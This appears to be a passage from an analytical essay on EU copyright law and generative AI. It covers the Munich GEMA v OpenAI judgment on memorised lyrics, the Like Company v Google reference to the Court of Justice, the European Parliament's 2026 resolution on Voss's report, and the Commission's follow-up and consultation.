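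Some of the outputs came from custom versions of the chatbot, which GEMA's lawyers had set up with a note saying that it knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the judgment on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, objected that the prompts only looked simple and that the court had accepted selected screenshots as proof. But telling a chatbot that it knows a song does not give it the words, so the objection is stronger on who is responsible for an output than on whether the model contained the lyrics.

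The court then held that a memorised text is a copy in the legal sense, because the model fixes it in a physical form from which it can be made perceptible again. An MP3 file is still a copy of the music even though it discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter an image's data throughout the file. So it did not matter that nobody could locate "Atemlos" in the model. It also did not matter whether this is called storing the data or, as OpenAI preferred, reflecting what the model had learned from the whole training set (*LG München*, translated by datenrecht.ch).

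OpenAI relied on the German version of Article 4, among other defences. The judges agreed that language models generally fall within the scope of the mining exceptions. They distinguished between preparing the training data, training the model and using it afterwards. They found that the exception covers copies made during preparation but not works that remain in the model, because keeping those works goes beyond what analysis requires. As PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) explained, the court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. The legislators had assumed that analysis does not affect the owner's economic interests, but a model that can reproduce a work does affect them.

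Commentators disagree about what this means for training in general. According to an editor's headnote to the published judgment, the exception covers copying to prepare the data but not copying during training. The law firm Freshfields read the judgment as excluding training only if memorisation occurs. Paul Keller read it the same way in Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), quoting a passage in which the court withholds the exception if state-of-the-art technology cannot prevent memorisation. That passage makes their narrower reading more convincing.

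The judgment records that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training material, and that memorisation mainly affects large models. If so, the exception might cover the training of large models in theory but rarely in practice. Keller doubted that developers could prove to a court that a model had not memorised its training material. He proposed a minimum threshold, so that a model's ability to repeat fifteen words would not be enough for an infringement.

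Others want to change how the law classifies memorisation. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, argued that treating it as infringement undermines the mining exceptions and favours closed models over open ones. Developers cannot selectively remove what a model has memorised, which makes the usual remedies hard to apply. He suggested either placing memorisation outside the reproduction right or adding further criteria before it counts as infringement. The guest post on IPKat would treat memorisation as "incidental inclusion", which a separate exception in the 2001 directive covers. That exception seems a poor fit for a chatbot that recites most of a song on request, and member states may choose whether to adopt it.

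The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose its revenue from the infringements and to pay damages. The judgment is not final, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich. The Regional Court has since applied the same reasoning to melodies in GEMA's case against Suno, a music generator, as Conventus Law reported.

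According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges considered the mining exception so clearly inapplicable that they saw no need to refer the matter to the Court of Justice, and they noted that a pending Hungarian case would clarify the law.

### *Like Company v Google*

In the Hungarian case, Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles, and that Gemini had reproduced them and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. One of the articles was about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

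The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The first is whether a chatbot makes a press article available to the public when its answer contains protected parts of the article. The second is whether training reproduces works, given that it turns them into tokens and learns linguistic patterns from them. The third is whether Article 4 permits that reproduction, if it occurs. The fourth is whether the provider reproduces an article when the chatbot answers a user's query with protected content.

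Scholars took positions well before the opinion. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) concluded that the mining exception does not fit generative uses once the three-step test is applied. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes no money or instructions from interested parties, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Creators might still have no real say over the use of their work and no fair share of the revenue.

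The Court held a six-hour hearing in March 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026). Some of Advocate General Szpunar's questions alarmed Guadamuz, who had written about AI and mining since 2012. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026), Guadamuz feared that Szpunar might stop treating a model's inputs separately from its outputs. Szpunar later kept the two separate. Guadamuz also co-wrote another study of the case, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), which Google funded.

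He advised the judges to declare both questions about training inadmissible. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, he reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He answered the questions anyway, for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 as a rule permits training on protected works.

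Szpunar reasoned that training involves acts of reproduction, and that the text, context and purpose of the mining exception cover them. He found that the three-step test does not require a different reading, because training is a special case, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and does not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders.

The words "as a rule" make this position compatible with the Munich judgment. A court could accept that Article 4 covers ordinary training and still find infringement where a model has memorised a particular song. The two positions would conflict only if ordinary training always involved memorisation.

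The Court often follows its Advocates General, as Cornelißen noted, but if it follows Szpunar here, it will not address training. It had not ruled by early December 2026.

Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers does not depend on Article 4. Anyone may repeat the bare facts in an article, but he thought that Gemini's retrieval-augmented generation could infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reused the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original.

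He also believed that this would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disagreed because, as the opinion itself noted, Google's bots collect pages for both its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. The publisher would lose more from a block than Google would. This is less of a problem for training, because a publisher can opt out of that through Google-Extended without blocking the bots.

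## The committee's return to the question in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, more than a year before Szpunar's opinion, Axel Voss asked Parliament to take the opposite view of Article 4. Voss had led Parliament's negotiations on the 2019 Directive, and JURI had made him rapporteur again, for an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI. In *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), he wrote that legislators had not designed Article 4 for AI training.

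Nobre and Nielbock of COMMUNIA noted that the draft followed a JURI workshop and Lucchi's study. Voss complained that developers were using protected works without paying, and that rightsholders could not easily opt out or check whether anyone had respected their opt-outs. He wanted the Commission to act before its planned review of the Directive.

### What Voss now says about Article 4

Voss (2026) explained his position more fully in the explanatory statement to the committee's final report, *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The rapporteur writes this statement, and members do not vote on it. Voss argued that legislators had not drafted Article 4 to allow the mass use of protected works through generative AI, and certainly not to build competing products. He thought relying on it was probably incompatible with international copyright principles. He also criticised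 the EU's legislators for bringing Article 4 into the AI Act without working out the consequences.

Voss took part in the 2018 and 2019 negotiations, so his account deserves some weight. But he gave it years later, while asking for new rules, and the record also shows a wish to help AI developers in general.

Voss's proposal also fits poorly with his reading of the law. He reads Article 4 as not covering training, which means developers already need a licence for nearly every protected work they copy. Yet the draft asked for a new exception, or a wider Article 4, that would let them train without a licence on any work whose owner had not opted out.

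In return, the draft called for an immediate obligation on developers to pay. In the explanatory statement, Voss suggested a flat fee of 5 to 7% of global turnover until permanent rules were in place.

### From the draft to the resolution

Members tabled 370 amendments, published in the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2025). The negotiators then replaced them with a single agreed text, the European Parliament's *Compromise amendment proposals* (2026), dated 19 January. JURI approved the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, and tabled it on 25 February. In 2018 the Socialists had split over the Directive and the Greens had opposed it. In 2026 all five Socialists and the one Green who voted supported the report, while one member of Voss's group, Henrik Dahl, voted against it.

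The plenary adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Its text is the same as the committee's because nobody tabled further amendments, according to COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright*. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the resolution, published by the European Parliament (2026).

| Subject | Voss's draft, June 2025 | Resolution, March 2026 | Would it need new law? |
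|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 and training | Training "currently not covered" | "Ambiguities" that need swift clarification (1) | Not necessarily; a court could clarify |
| Legal framework | New or wider exception, with an opt-out | Additional framework for licensing (2) | Yes |
| Opt-outs | Central register at the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) | Commission to assess a few standard formats, with EUIPO managing a list (10) | Partly |
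| Payment | Immediate obligation to pay | Voluntary licensing (9, 11, 19); Commission to examine payment for past uses (21) | Only for compulsory payment |
| Failure to disclose training data | Irrebuttable presumption of use | Rebuttable presumption of use (24) | Yes |
| Press content | No separate demand | "Full control"; consent for uses beyond training (5, 6) | Yes, for uses beyond training |
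| Training outside the EU | Adapt the principle of territoriality | Apply EU copyright law and bar models that do not comply (16) | Probably |

Other paragraphs concern enforcing existing law. Parliament asked the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to enforce the copyright commitments in the Code of Practice "robustly" (14). It also wanted the Commission to act against large platforms that favour their own AI services (8).

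Paragraph 3 takes a position on pirated material, though it may look like a restatement of the law. It excludes all "pirated and infringing copies" from lawful access, whereas Szpunar later excluded only obviously illegal sources. On Parliament's reading, a developer could not rely on Article 4 to copy a photograph that a blogger had reposted without permission, even if nothing on the page showed that permission was missing.

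### Whether Parliament now accepts that the exceptions cover training

The committee dropped Voss's claim that Article 4 does not cover training, along with the proposed new exception. Before the vote, COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) called the change a clear improvement but found the reference to "ambiguities" problematic and recommended rejecting the report. After the plenary vote, COMMUNIA wrote that Parliament now recognised that the exceptions apply to AI training.

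COMMUNIA's reading goes further than the resolution, in which Parliament listed the lawfulness of using protected works in training datasets among the open legal questions. But Parliament also counted developers' disregard of opt-outs as a breach of copyright rules. This gives COMMUNIA some support, because an opt-out has little purpose unless Article 4 would otherwise allow the use. Parliament dropped Voss's position without clearly adopting the opposite one.

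Universities, libraries, researchers and start-ups had campaigned for this change. Their *Joint statement on the European Parliament's own-initiative report*, organised by the European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), urged members to reject any limit on the exceptions and any suggestion that the exceptions do not fully cover training on lawfully accessible data. It argued that legislators had introduced them explicitly to foster AI, "including generative AI". The record from 2016 to 2019 supports the claim about AI in general but not the claim about generative AI.

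The groups also wanted to stop publishers' technical locks from blocking mining under Article 3. Parliament asked more generally that research, education and non-commercial innovation remain unrestricted (4). It added that researchers may exploit their results commercially if rightsholders give the necessary permission.

### Training data and the burden of proof

A rightsholder who suspects that a developer has used her work usually cannot prove it. The AI Act requires only a summary of the training data, which Voss called completely inadequate because it cannot show which works a developer used. In a recital, Parliament called for an itemised list of every protected item used. Paragraph 12 uses the looser term "source documentation", which developers would lodge with an intermediary such as EUIPO. Developers would also have to make their crawlers identifiable and keep detailed records of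 what they collect for live answers.

COMMUNIA considered this unworkable. It argued that training sets are too large and varied for anyone to list every protected work in them, and that detailed records of live retrieval would raise privacy concerns and costs without a clear public benefit. The first objection is only partly convincing. LAION published links to billions of images, so a developer can list what it has copied. Identifying which of those items are protected and who owns them is much harder, because copyright arises without registration.

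If a developer failed to meet these duties, a court would presume that it had trained on the claimant's work. Under Voss's draft, the developer could not have rebutted this presumption, even with proof that it had never copied the work. The resolution lets the developer rebut it, which COMMUNIA thought more reasonable. EARE still worried that shifting the burden of proof would discourage researchers and start-ups from building models, and preferred proper use of the AI Act's existing transparency rules.

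The presumption could decide some cases. Szpunar saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Under Parliament's proposal, Like Company would not have needed such evidence if Google had breached its transparency duties.

### Payment, licensing and the press

Authors' groups supported the project from the beginning. The Authors' Rights Initiative, a German alliance, welcomed the draft as "highly needed" in its *Statement on the Draft JURI Report by MEP Axel Voss* (2025), but noted that some rightsholders wanted a strict opt-in, under which developers would have to ask permission first. After the committee vote, CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, said in *JURI Committee Adopts Report on Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) that creators whose works train AI are entitled to fair compensation. It answered the charge that this would hold back AI by saying that innovation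 and copyright can coexist.

Parliament favoured voluntary licences, including collective agreements for each sector. It asked the Commission only to "examine" payment for past uses, and it opposed any global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment (21). Voss's proposed turnover fee, which appears a few pages later in the same document, does not strictly contradict that position because the fee was temporary, but members clearly preferred negotiated prices.

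The demands on press content caused the sharpest disagreement. Under paragraph 5, rightsholders, especially in the press, should have "full control" over training on their content, based on a working way to exclude it. Paragraph 6 requires their express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, and suggests extending the press publishers' right to cover those uses. COMMUNIA called this unacceptable, objecting that press and media content would gain privileged status over other works and in effect fall outside the mining exceptions.

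COMMUNIA's reading is right for live retrieval, since a developer would need permission even if the publisher had never opted out. It is less convincing for training, because paragraph 5 describes something close to the existing opt-out. Still, the loose phrase "full control" could support a stricter rule later. Voss defended special treatment for the press on democratic grounds, arguing that a few companies increasingly control how people reach information and that an independent press needs payment when those companies process its articles automatically.

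Szczepanski (2026), in *AI and copyright*, reported that the cultural sector welcomed the resolution and concluded that members had sided with the sector against the technology companies. This fairly describes the paragraphs on payment and the press, but on the scope of Article 4 the text had moved towards the research groups' position.

### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy decides whether the copy infringes. If an American company copies a German photographer's pictures on servers in Virginia to train a model, American law governs the copying. Article 4 and the photographer's opt-out do not apply, even if the company later offers the model in Berlin.

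Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, every provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. The aim was to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais told MLex that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

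A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create an obligation on its own. A regulator enforces the AI Act's duty, so the AI Office might act against the American company for ignoring opt-outs while the photographer still had no claim in a German court for the copying in Virginia.

Parliament wanted to close this gap. Voss's draft had said that territoriality "needs to be adapted", as far as international law permits. In paragraph 16, Parliament affirmed that the principle "should be construed" so that EU copyright law applies to every generative model offered in the EU, and that models which breach it are barred from the market. But a recital of the same resolution says that territoriality "must be adapted", which is a job for legislators rather than for courts construing existing law. New legislation looks necessary, because paragraph 16 relies on recital 106, which is a weak basis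 for extending the reproduction right to copies made abroad.

The argument for paragraph 16 is fair competition. A European developer has to respect opt-outs, while a rival that trains abroad can ignore them and sell to the same customers. But the EU would be penalising copying that was lawful where it happened, and other countries could apply their own rules to European models in the same way.

The Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI* may give rightsholders a narrower basis for a claim. If a model that has memorised a song is itself a copy of the song, storing the model on a server in the EU could infringe copyright there, wherever the developer trained it.

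Szpunar considered training outside the EU only in the hypothetical part of his opinion, which the judges may leave aside. He did think the chatbot's live use of press articles was relevant, and concluded that the press publishers' right can apply to it without conflicting with the principle of territoriality.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission drew up its reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, in the spring of 2026. In it, the Commission welcomed the resolution but mostly promised to examine issues.

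The Commission left the scope of Article 4 to the Court of Justice, where the *Like Company* case was pending. But it cited recital 105 of the AI Act, under which providers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. That suggests the Commission regards Article 4 as relevant to training. If the judges follow Advocate General Szpunar, however, the case will not provide the clarification the Commission was waiting for.

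It also left the Court to decide what counts as a valid opt-out, while continuing its work on agreed protocols. The registry it was studying would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content and might let a crawler recognise a photographer's picture on somebody else's website.

On the press, the Commission said it would examine whether the 2019 publishers' right had helped publishers sell licences, and whether current law could limit the harm when chatbot answers replace articles. It would also explore ways to make licensing easier and strengthen enforcement. It proposed nothing on payment for past uses, although it listed paragraph 21 among those it was answering.

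The Commission defended its template for training-data summaries, which requires providers to name their crawlers and list the top 10% of the internet domains they have scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommended that providers voluntarily give rightsholders more information on request, and said it would explore further mechanisms. It did not commit to a presumption of use, and it did not respond to paragraph 16 on training abroad.

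### The review and a possible new directive

In its reply, the Commission said it was preparing the review of the 2019 Directive and would examine the effects of both mining exceptions and whether they were still relevant. The review is unlikely to change the Directive's text for now, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*. The Commission is handling possible new measures on AI in a separate process.

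The Commission opened a call for evidence on those measures on 13 May 2026. *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI), gave the planned law's title as a "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". The Commission was considering whether rightsholders have enough information about training data and whether licensing needs further help, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The call drew 442 responses, and MLex described opinions as "stubbornly divided".

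A more detailed consultation followed on 29 September. It covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

The Commission had separated this initiative from the review of the Directive, but Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for the consultation, raised both mining exceptions. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, wanted the EU to clarify and broaden Article 3 and let researchers share the datasets they mine, so that others can reproduce their findings. For Article 4, it proposed a common opt-out standard and an EU registry. It also suggested a levy to support open information, without a new right to payment for rightsholders.

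The consultation closed on 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion, so few respondents can have taken his view of Article 4 into account. The Commission had not published a proposal by early December 2026. MLex reported that one might come in early 2027, while OPI expected it sometime that year.
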